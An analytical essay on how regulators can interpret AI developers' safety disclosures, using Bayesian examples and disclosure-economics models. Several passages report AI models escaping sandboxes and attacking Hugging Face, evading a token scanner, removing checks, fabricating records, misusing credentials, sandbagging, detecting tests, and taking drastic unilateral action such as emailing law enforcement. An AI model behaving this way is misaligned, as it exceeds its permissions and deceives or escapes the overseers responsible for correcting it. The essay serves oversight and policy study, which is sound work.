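# What AI developers' public safety disclosures tell regulators about model hazards

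## What does a developer know about its models' hazards that a regulator does not?

Safety disclosures are documents and statements in which an AI developer tells the public about the dangers of its models. They cover what the models can do, how the developer tested them, and what it has done to prevent harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers publish them when they release a major model. The dangers include misuse, such as using a model to help carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what the developer or the user intended.

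Regulators, meaning public authorities that can restrict, investigate or penalise a developer, read these disclosures to help them decide whether to permit a model, restrict it or investigate its developer. They have to decide without observing the hazard, so they may permit a dangerous model that harms other people, or restrict a harmless one that the public would have found useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

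The developer faces much less of this uncertainty. It knows which data it trained on, which safety problems came up during development and how its models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this is never made public. Economists call such knowledge private information. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. But the regulator cannot learn what is withheld by building its own copy, since training one state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

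### What stays inside the company

A developer has unpublished test results and training logs, while an outsider sees only the finished model. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described how the company counts signs of misalignment step by step during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI uses these counts when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a training run.

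Developers also have models that they never release to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI systems that had escaped their test environment carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver was a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. No outside tester could have examined that model without OpenAI's permission.

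Regulators also don't learn of near misses unless the company reports them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes some in unusual detail. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the office messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and uploaded the results to a public code repository, as the benchmark's instructions asked. In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model split the token in two and reassembled it while the program ran, so the scanner did not detect it.

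OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of single ones. When it replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low in severity. One of those was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out. That command left no public trace, unlike the upload to the code repository, where other participants copied the method before OpenAI could withdraw it.

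Outsiders also cannot see how safeguards change over time. OpenAI wrote that it made the first version of its monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, without weakening it. That may well be true, but only someone with the company's logs could check. Safeguards that a developer tries and drops before release are even harder to see, because no public document has to mention them.

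### How some of it becomes public

The best-known channel is the system card, also called a model card or model report, which a developer publishes with a model and which covers capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework comes earlier and sets out the developer's rules for which hazards it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a given threshold. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Risk reports make a broader argument about how much danger a developer's models pose at a given date, and they can include models in internal use. Anthropic has published one on sabotage by its models, for which it shared internal materials with METR, an independent evaluator, and answered METR's questions.

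Incident reports describe individual failures. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a regular process for publishing them and was released with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* lists targets of six business days for a case that is ready and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex cases. OpenAI warned that the six cases do not show how often misalignment occurs and, as NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds, that they are not a full account of the known cases. A regulator can therefore learn from an incident report that a behaviour is possible, but very little about how often it occurs.

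Developers' actions also reveal what they know about hazards. OpenAI's decision to pause its long-running model was some evidence that it considered the model hazardous, since staff lost a tool they wanted.

All these channels work worst for models in internal use, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fix that. They are concerned with models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or running evaluations, whether or not the public can use the same models. They sort the missing information into four categories:

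- capabilities, including benchmark scores and the share of the company's internal computing that goes to these models
- usage, including how long the models run without a human steering them
- safety mitigations, and how hard the developer has tried to break them
- governance, such as prohibited uses and who has access

From the full list they pick four questions that should be easy for developers to answer. Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and what will it do if it sees one? How much do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models? What safeguards apply? What proportion of changes to the training pipeline do human experts review, and how? The last question looks the most useful, because the answer should include a number and a vague answer would be easy to spot.

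Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a summary for the public and the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties. A section in the system card would be easier for developers, but it would miss work that isn't linked to a particular release. They admit that outsiders may be unable to verify anything in these reports, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record can embarrass them later. This seems too hopeful, because a record deters deception only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and perhaps nobody will if the model is never released. They also concede that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

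### The model and the company are separate unknowns

A regulator reading these documents wants to learn how hazardous the model is and how careful the developer is, including how hard it looks for dangers, how well it contains those it finds, and whether it would delay a product because of them. Evidence of how hazardous a model is can be poor evidence of how careful its developer is. A careful developer may have a very dangerous model and restrict access to it, and a company that sells a harmless model may be careless for years without anyone noticing.

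OpenAI reported that its long-running model broke out of a sandbox. This is bad news about the model but fairly good news about the company, since by OpenAI's own account staff noticed, cut off access and wrote it up. A system card with no alarming findings is harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the company may not have looked very hard.

The remedies also differ. A hazardous model calls for limits on that model, but if the developer is careless, the company needs to be inspected, including models the regulator doesn't know about. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the questions about capabilities mostly concern how hazardous the model is, and those about mitigations and governance mostly concern how careful the developer is.

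### What one passed test is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is hazardous. This is its prior, the probability it assigns before seeing a disclosure. The developer runs one test, which flags 60% of hazardous models and no safe ones. The model passes, and the developer reports this honestly. What probability should the regulator now assign to the model being hazardous?

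Picture 100 models like this one. Thirty are hazardous, and the test catches 18 of them and misses 12. The 70 safe models all pass. That makes 82 passes, of which 12 belong to hazardous models. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(hazardous, given a pass) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.82 ≈ 0.15

One honest pass has halved the regulator's estimate of the probability that the model is hazardous, but the revised figure, called the posterior, is still well above zero. A fail would have made the regulator certain that the model is hazardous, because this test never flags a safe model.

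More tests help only if they fail in different ways. If a second test also catches 60% of hazardous models, independently of the first, the probability that a model passing both is hazardous falls to 0.048/0.748, about 0.06. If the second test misses the same 12 models as the first, the probability stays at 0.15. A long list of passed tests can therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than it appears, and the regulator usually cannot tell how much the tests' failures overlap.

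*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning on a larger scale to show where it fails. Its example is a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned one would slip insecure code into 1% of its tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned drop below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the 1% rate is the same in tests and in real work. If a misaligned assistant can tell the two apart and writes insecure code only in real work, it passes all 1,000 tests, just as an aligned one would, and the odds stay even.

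They compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected official tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen's engineers installed the software that did this, but an AI developer may not know that its model detects tests and changes its behavior.

### What the developer does not know either

A developer knows more than a regulator about its models' hazards, but its knowledge is also incomplete. Tests reveal only what testers manage to bring out of a model, and their effort to do so is called elicitation. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A team with little time or access may find nothing in a model that has many hazards. In experiments, models have also performed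 worse on tests than they are able to, which is known as sandbagging.

The long-running model surprised OpenAI partly for this reason. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when the sandbox blocked them, and tests made for shorter tasks had not captured what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI now also uses auditor agents, which are AI systems that search for misbehaviour in other models. It gives them a lot of computing power and lets them adapt the situation as they go. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. A developer that searched less thoroughly might have honestly reported fewer problems.

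Some models recognise when they are being tested, which poses a different difficulty. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions, in its written reasoning, that it may be in a test. The rate can rise within a single training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports 2% at an early checkpoint and 20.6% at a late one. Developers do not have to train for it deliberately. OpenAI found that in o3 and later models, reasoning about grading and oversight, which it calls metagaming, increased during training meant to improve capabilities. The trend seems to have continued, since the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

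A joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, suggests that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained two models against covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and in o3 the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed the thought of being tested from the models' reasoning, and decreased when they added it. Some of the improvement after training may therefore have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

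Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use, so a regulator cannot simply mark every safety score down. A November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

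Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that it tested respect for warnings, but in 22.8% of those where they inferred that it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. This is presumably because a model watching for planted instructions will also ignore a genuine warning. The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and there were only six models. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking models even though its scores did not match their actual success rates.

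More realistic tests help up to a point. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that models suspect they are being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, which is not true of traditional tests. But OpenAI cautions that inconsistencies in the simulated replies of software tools can still reveal the test, and that an environment that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

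The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faced a similar limit as an outside evaluator. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. Their simulation of ordinary coding work was realistic enough that the best model could distinguish it from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests to the models than real work did, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model inclined to sabotage, because it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection. They also had the full written reasoning of Anthropic's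 models but not of GPT-5, so what a government could learn depended on what each company had shared.

A count of mentions gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. This casts doubt on the 60% catch rate in the regulator's worked example. If the test catches only 20% of hazardous models, a pass lowers the probability that the model is hazardous from 0.30 to only 0.24/0.94, or about 0.26. If the test instead catches 60% but also flags one safe model in ten, as it might when models misbehave in tests but not in use, a fail no longer proves that the model is hazardous. It raises the probability to 0.18/0.25, or 0.72. The developer is better placed than the regulator to estimate these rates, but it may not know them either.

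## Will a developer publish bad results when nobody requires it?

Suppose a developer has tested a new model for some hazard, the regulator doesn't know the result, and no law requires the developer to publish it. In 1981 two economists argued that, under certain conditions, someone in the developer's position has a reason to publish even fairly bad results. The regulator knows that developers like to publish good news, so it will be suspicious of a developer that publishes nothing, and developers will publish to avoid that suspicion. Economists call this process unravelling.

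Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why a seller would disclose even a low number voluntarily. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. He can print the exact number on the box, a minimum or nothing, but he cannot lie. If he prints nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". If he writes "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have written "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller may as well print the true number.

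The seller in Grossman's model is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again. Grossman chose this case because it gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. The result still holds, so it doesn't depend on competition or on the seller's concern for its reputation. That makes it useful for thinking about AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data on his product and can report or conceal each one. He called this a persuasion game and mentioned a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another example.

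### How silence comes to mean the worst

In a simple example, models come in four equally likely hazard levels, from 1 (least hazardous) to 4 (most hazardous). Each developer knows its model's level from testing. The regulator imposes stricter restrictions the higher it expects the level to be, so every developer wants the regulator's estimate to be as low as possible.

At first the regulator treats silence as uninformative and assigns a silent developer the average level, 2.5. Developers at levels 1 and 2 do better by publishing, so they publish, while those at levels 3 and 4 stay silent. The regulator then realises that only levels 3 and 4 are silent and raises its estimate for silent developers to 3.5, so a level 3 developer also does better by publishing. Only level 4 developers now stay silent, so the regulator assigns silent developers level 4, and a level 4 developer gets the same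 restrictions whether it publishes or not. These steps don't have to play out over time, since a developer that can follow the reasoning will publish straight away.

Milgrom's shorter proof does not use these rounds. Any developer can publish its exact result, so it will never accept an estimate above its true level. A regulator that draws correct inferences is also right on average across all developers, so if it underestimated one, it would have to overestimate another. But the overestimated developer would publish its exact result, so the regulator does not underestimate any developer.

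The argument also applies to vague statements. If a developer says that its model is "no higher than level 3", the regulator should assume level 3. Likewise, if a developer says in a system card only that a model falls below the company's threshold for dangerous capability, the regulator should assume it falls just below.

All this has a striking implication for policy. Grossman distinguishes laws against lying from laws that require disclosure, and if unravelling works fully, a regulator needs only the laws against lying. It could punish forged results and rely on developers' self-interest for everything else. But the argument depends on four assumptions:

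- The developer has a result, and the regulator knows that it has one.
- Publishing is free.
- The developer can withhold a result but cannot forge it.
- The regulator draws the right inference from silence and acts on it.

Hard evidence is a result that a developer can withhold but not forge, because others can check it. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond and the medical school a doctor attended. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is not hard evidence, because nobody can settle what "best" means. Cheap talk is a statement that a developer can make freely and that nobody can check. Unravelling does not work with cheap talk, because a level 4 developer could claim to be at level 1.

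The regulator also has to respond to what it reads. Milgrom's game has another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets it aside because a buyer is unlikely to ignore precise information about a product. But a regulator with no power to restrict models, or too few staff to read the reports, might well produce that outcome.

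### When the developer may have nothing to publish

Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests relaxing this assumption by making the amount of data the salesman has random and impossible to check, but he doesn't pursue the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied managers who withhold information such as annual earnings forecasts. Releasing a forecast affects the firm's share price but not its future earnings, so protecting trade secrets cannot explain why managers withhold it. In the model economists now associate with Dye, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, calls this "probabilistic information endowment".

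To see what it does to unravelling, suppose that developers have a test result only half the time. Picture eight developers, two at each hazard level, one of which has a result and one of which doesn't. The developers with results at levels 1 and 2 publish them. The other six are silent. Four of these have nothing to publish, one at each level, and the remaining two are hiding results of 3 and 4. The average level of the silent group is:

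(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 6 = 17/6 ≈ 2.83

A developer with a result of 3 stays silent because it prefers an estimate of 2.83, and a developer with a result of 4 gains even more from silence. Unravelling therefore stops halfway, even though everyone is rational and nobody lies.

If the regulator treated all silence as level 4, the developer with a result of 3 would start publishing again. But the silent group would then be the four developers with no result and one with a result of 4, whose average level is 2.8. The regulator would be restricting several fairly safe models as if they were the most dangerous kind. If it corrected its estimate to 2.8, the developer with a result of 3 would stop publishing.

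Developers conceal less when more of them have results. In this example, level 3 developers start to publish once more than two-thirds of developers have a result. If nine in ten have one, the regulator's estimate for a silent developer rises to about 3.54, and only level 4 developers hide. So a regulator can learn a good deal from knowing that a test took place, even without knowing the result. A safety framework that commits a company to a specific test helps because a missing result then looks suspicious.

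Concealment also harms developers that have no bad results to hide. An untested model at level 1 gets an estimate of 2.83 because it looks the same as models whose developers are hiding bad results. This gives its developer a reason to run the test, although a duty to publish the result could weaken that reason.

A regulator can sometimes detect concealment afterwards. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, they reveal that they had been withholding it. In the hazard example, an outside researcher might publish evidence that makes the regulator raise its estimate for a silent developer from 2.83 to 4. A developer that had a result of 3 all along would now want to publish it,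 which would reveal the earlier concealment.

The same could happen with a real AI company. If it answers a critical report with a reassuring test that it ran six months earlier, the regulator learns about the company's openness as well as about the model. The date matters because a company might have run the test only after the criticism appeared. This method exposes only developers whose unpublished results are milder than the rumour. A developer with a result of 4 has nothing reassuring to release and will probably stay silent.

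### When publishing is costly

The other standard explanation for incomplete unravelling is that disclosure itself harms the discloser. Smith's lecture attributes this explanation to a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia. Suppose every developer has a result and the regulator knows this, but publishing harms a developer as much as a 0.75 increase in its estimated hazard level would.

When the regulator assumes that a silent developer is at level 2.5, a level 1 developer publishes, because its total burden would be only 1.75. The silent developers are now at levels 2, 3 and 4, so the regulator's estimate for them rises to 3. A level 2 developer then publishes too, because its burden would be 2.75. The estimate rises again to 3.5, but a level 3 developer stays silent, because its burden from publishing would be 3.75. The regulator then knows that each silent developer is at level 3 or 4, but can't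 tell which.

Strictness helps the regulator here. The regulator can announce in advance that it will treat silence as level 4. A level 3 developer then faces 3.75 if it publishes and 4 if it stays silent, so it publishes. Only level 4 developers stay silent, which makes the announcement accurate. In the earlier case, where some developers had no result, the same policy led the regulator to misjudge them. In practice, a regulator often won't know whether a company is silent because it has no result or because publishing is costly, which is a reason to find out before treating all silence as level 4.

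For AI developers, the risks of publishing include liability, lost trade secrets and misuse of the published details. Regulators can infer different things from a developer's silence depending on which of these risks led to it.

Liability makes bad results riskier to publish than good ones. If a company reports that its model can help with a cyberattack and somebody later uses it for one, the report is written evidence that the company knew of the danger. This risk is greatest for the developers that the regulator most needs to hear from, so liability gives the regulator more reason to worry when a developer publishes nothing.

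Bad publicity can also discourage disclosure. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the press and law enforcement, in test scenarios where the users were doing something seriously wrong. Hostile news coverage followed. Some observers complained that the press was punishing Anthropic for its openness, while others thought the behaviour deserved the criticism. Unravelling requires the public to suspect a silent company of being more dangerous than a candid one, so it fails if the public draws the opposite conclusion.

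A company may withhold good safety results as well as bad ones to protect trade secrets. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors. Safety knowledge can also be a commercial advantage in itself, which Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found was one reason companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data. If a regulator cannot tell how valuable a company's secrets are, the company's silence is weaker evidence of a hazard.

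The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold results, because some of the harm from publishing them would fall on the public. A detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help attackers do the same, and Delaney and colleagues add that sharing some results with foreign governments could affect national security. They think the risk varies by field. Research on mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, is relatively safe to publish, but some research on how models withstand attacks is not.

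A developer can usually separate a result from the method that produced it. It could report that testers defeated a safeguard in 30 of 100 attempts without describing the attacks, and share the details with the regulator in confidence. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold the method but seems a much weaker reason to withhold the number. There will be exceptions, such as when just knowing that an attack is possible would tell attackers where to look.

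### How people judge silence in the laboratory

Even if every developer has a result and can publish it for free, unravelling happens only if readers think badly enough of results that developers withhold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with laboratory experiments. In the basic game, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders could hide the number but not misreport it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

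If unravelling worked fully, senders would show every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender showed nothing. In practice, senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers, at least without repeated feedback.

Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected each other to do. Senders expected receivers to be lenient, and this expectation was right on average. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they thought receivers would act, which suggests that they were not hiding numbers out of confusion or habit.

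A lenient regulator would have the same problem. In the example with four hazard levels, if the regulator keeps its first estimate of 2.5 for silent developers, only developers at levels 1 and 2 will publish. The silent developers have an average level of 3.5, so the regulator underestimates them by a full level. If it is somewhat more suspicious and raises its estimate to 3.25, level 3 developers will publish, but a level 4 developer can still get an estimate three-quarters of a level too low by hiding its result. Leniency therefore makes the regulator underestimate silent developers and also leads more developers to stay silent.

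The experiment is good evidence about how receivers draw inferences because the game met the other conditions for unravelling. The receiver knew that the sender had a number, and the sender could show it for free but could not forge it. The receivers' leniency therefore can't be explained by uncertainty about whether a result existed, as it might be in real life.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about expert regulators. They have staff, time to deliberate and legal duties, and they deal repeatedly with the same few companies. Unlike the receivers, they can also ask a developer why a result is missing. An official who regularly reads system cards should be more alert to omissions than someone playing an unfamiliar game, and might even be too suspicious. The experiment does not show how large an expert's error would be, or whether there would be one.

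Lack of feedback is still a concern, because people learn to distrust silence by finding out what was withheld. Someone who repeatedly guesses a hidden number and is then shown it can correct a tendency to guess too high. An AI regulator may wait years to learn what a company withheld, and may never learn if nobody exploits the hazard. Its expertise may not help much if it rarely discovers its mistakes.

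### What AI developers keep to themselves

These conditions hold better for some AI hazards than for others. If a company's safety framework promises a test for dangerous cyber capabilities before each major release, and the company releases a model without giving the result, the regulator knows that a result should exist. It can then treat the omission as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyer treats a box without a label. The regulator can infer far less when a company doesn't publish an exploratory study of how a model behaves internally, because nobody outside the company expected a result. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, a regulator had no particular reason to notice that test results were missing for OpenAI's internal research model.

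Faked results are also harder to rule out than the theory assumes. Outsiders can rerun some tests on a public model, but they usually cannot reproduce a score that came from an early version, a private set of questions or a model with its safeguards removed. A score that nobody else can check is closer to an unsupported claim than to hard evidence.

AI companies have reportedly kept safety research to themselves. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Reflections on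 OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work was unpublished.

Unnamed current and former employees have given more mixed accounts. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, particularly for work that identified a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that its Superalignment team, a safety group since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Two Anthropic researchers said the company had a policy of publishing safety work, and one said this applied even when publishing hurt the company commercially. Both said that some work still went unpublished, partly because writing it up takes effort.

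This is weak evidence that companies hide hazards. The accounts come from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, who may not know how other teams decide what to publish. Former employees may have grievances, and current ones have reasons to be loyal. Most of the accounts date from 2025 or earlier, and policies may have changed since. The accounts also concern safety research in general, much of which covers techniques for making models safer and contains no bad news about any particular model.

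Developers also have benign reasons for not publishing results. Preparing a paper takes researchers away from other work, many internal results are small improvements that few outsiders would want to read about, and some findings would help attackers. These reasons could account for most of the unpublished work, and even a company that never suppressed a result for being embarrassing would leave some results unpublished.

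Counts of published papers can't show whether developers withhold bad results. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and nine were about safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous capabilities. None were about controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. Research on human feedback also makes products more useful, so the companies may have favored it for that reason and not to avoid uncomfortable topics. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses research that companies didn't publish or shared in some form other than a paper, so a company may have privately studied a topic on which it published no papers.

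Benign reasons for not publishing offer a regulator limited reassurance, because one developer's innocent silence can help another hide bad results. In the example with eight developers, four were silent because they had no result. If they had instead had results but no time to write them up, the regulator would still see six silent developers with an average level of 2.83, and the two with bad results would still benefit from being indistinguishable from the other four. The more common it is for safety work to go unpublished, the easier it becomes to withhold bad results without attracting suspicion.

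The most important question is whether a company's decision to publish depends on what the research found. A six-month embargo on every paper would delay good and bad news equally, but a rule against describing problems without solutions would hold back bad news in particular, because the company would keep quiet about hazards it cannot yet fix. The former OpenAI researcher's account is therefore more worrying than a general complaint about slow approval, though it comes from one anonymous person. Someone could test it by checking whether studies with bad results were less likely to be published, but this would require a list of all the studies a company had completed, which only the company has.

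## How can a true safety report mislead?

A developer can mislead a regulator even if every number it publishes is correct. It can pick a test that many hazardous models pass, or it can run several tests and publish only a good result. An outsider who checked the published result would find nothing wrong with it, so a law against lying would not help.

### Choosing a test that hazardous models can pass

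*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much someone can gain by choosing what evidence to produce. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order.

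If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only those 30. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

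An AI developer could do the same with a safety test. Suppose, as before, that the regulator starts with a 0.30 probability that a model is hazardous, and that it permits release only if this probability is 0.10 or lower. The regulator refuses release without a test, but with a perfect test it permits the 70% of models that are safe.

Now suppose the developer designs a test that every safe model passes and that a share q of hazardous models also pass. It wants q to be as large as possible, but a pass must still bring the regulator down to 0.10:

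0.30q / (0.30q + 0.70) = 0.10

0.30q = 0.03q + 0.07

q = 0.07 / 0.27 ≈ 0.26

The model then passes with probability 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.26, or about 0.778. Out of 100 models, the regulator permits all 70 safe ones and about 8 hazardous ones. One in ten of the models it permits is hazardous, which is the share it was willing to accept, so it has made no mistake.

No test would lead a regulator that reasons correctly to permit more releases. For each hazardous model it permits, it must also permit nine safe ones to keep the hazardous share of permitted models at one in ten, and only 70 models are safe.

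This test leaves the regulator no better off than if it had refused every model. A limit of 0.10 implies that the regulator considers releasing one hazardous model nine times as bad as releasing one safe model is good, so the harm from the 7.8 hazardous models cancels the benefit of the 70 safe ones. A perfect test would have let the regulator release the safe models without the hazardous ones.

A stricter limit would force the developer to choose a better test. If the regulator permitted release only when the probability of hazard was 0.05 or lower, the developer would need a test that no more than 12% of hazardous models pass, and its models would still be released almost 74% of the time. But the regulator would then have to refuse models with a 0.08 probability of hazard, which it considers worth releasing.

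### Why the developer has to commit in advance

The developer's plan works only if the regulator knows which test it will run and trusts the developer to report the full result. If the developer could secretly repeat a failed test with fresh questions, about 45% of hazardous models would pass at least once, and a reported pass would leave the probability of a hazard at 0.16. A regulator that suspected this would refuse release even after a pass, so developers of safe models couldn't release them either. The developer is therefore better off committing to a single test before it sees the result.

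The sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model may withhold a result, as long as the receiver knows which test was run and the sender cannot forge the outcome. The receiver then treats silence as a fail, because a sender with a pass would disclose it (this is called unravelling). Their clearest example of commitment is the drug trial. A company must submit the design to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, before it gathers any data, and a departure from the design invalidates the study. An AI developer that promises a test in its safety framework makes a weaker commitment, since it can usually rewrite the framework.

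Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that both sides start out equally ignorant, which is rarely true of an AI developer. A developer that already knew its model was safe would accept a perfect test, so the regulator should be suspicious of one that insists on an easier test. That suspicion makes persuasion harder. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than it gets in their model, so 77.8% is the highest average release rate developers could achieve against a regulator that reasons correctly.

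*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023), which also uses the example of a drug company designing trials for the FDA, repeats a common criticism of such models of disclosure, that it is unclear why both sides would start from the same probability. This matters because the developer has tuned its test closely to that probability. If the regulator starts from a 0.40 probability that the model is hazardous, a pass lowers that probability only to about 0.15, and the regulator refuses release. A developer that is unsure of the regulator's prior should therefore choose a harder test. If only a sixth of hazardous models could pass, a regulator starting from 0.40 would accept a pass, and a developer whose own estimate is 0.30 would still expect release 75% of the time.

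### Publishing one pass out of five

A developer can benefit from its choice of test even when the regulator knows exactly what it did. Selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish based on how they look, works best when the regulator doesn't know about it.

Suppose the developer runs five independent tests, each like the one in the opening example, which catches 60% of hazardous models and never flags a safe one. It publishes one pass and does not mention the other tests. A hazardous model fails all five with a probability of only 0.6⁵, or about 0.08, so 92% of hazardous models give the developer a pass to publish. Every safe model does too. If the regulator knows that developers habitually do this, its posterior should be:

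(0.30 × 0.92) / (0.30 × 0.92 + 0.70) ≈ 0.28

The published pass has barely changed the regulator's estimate. But a regulator that thinks the developer ran only one test will estimate 0.15. If the model had passed all five tests and the developer had published all the results, the correct figure would be about 0.004. The table shows how the gap widens as the developer runs more tests.

| Tests run | Hazardous models that pass at least one | Probability of hazard after one selected pass | Probability of hazard after passes on every test |
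|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.004 |

More testing makes a full report stronger and a selective one weaker. Neither happens if all the tests miss the same hazardous models.

Companies have also reported results selectively on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

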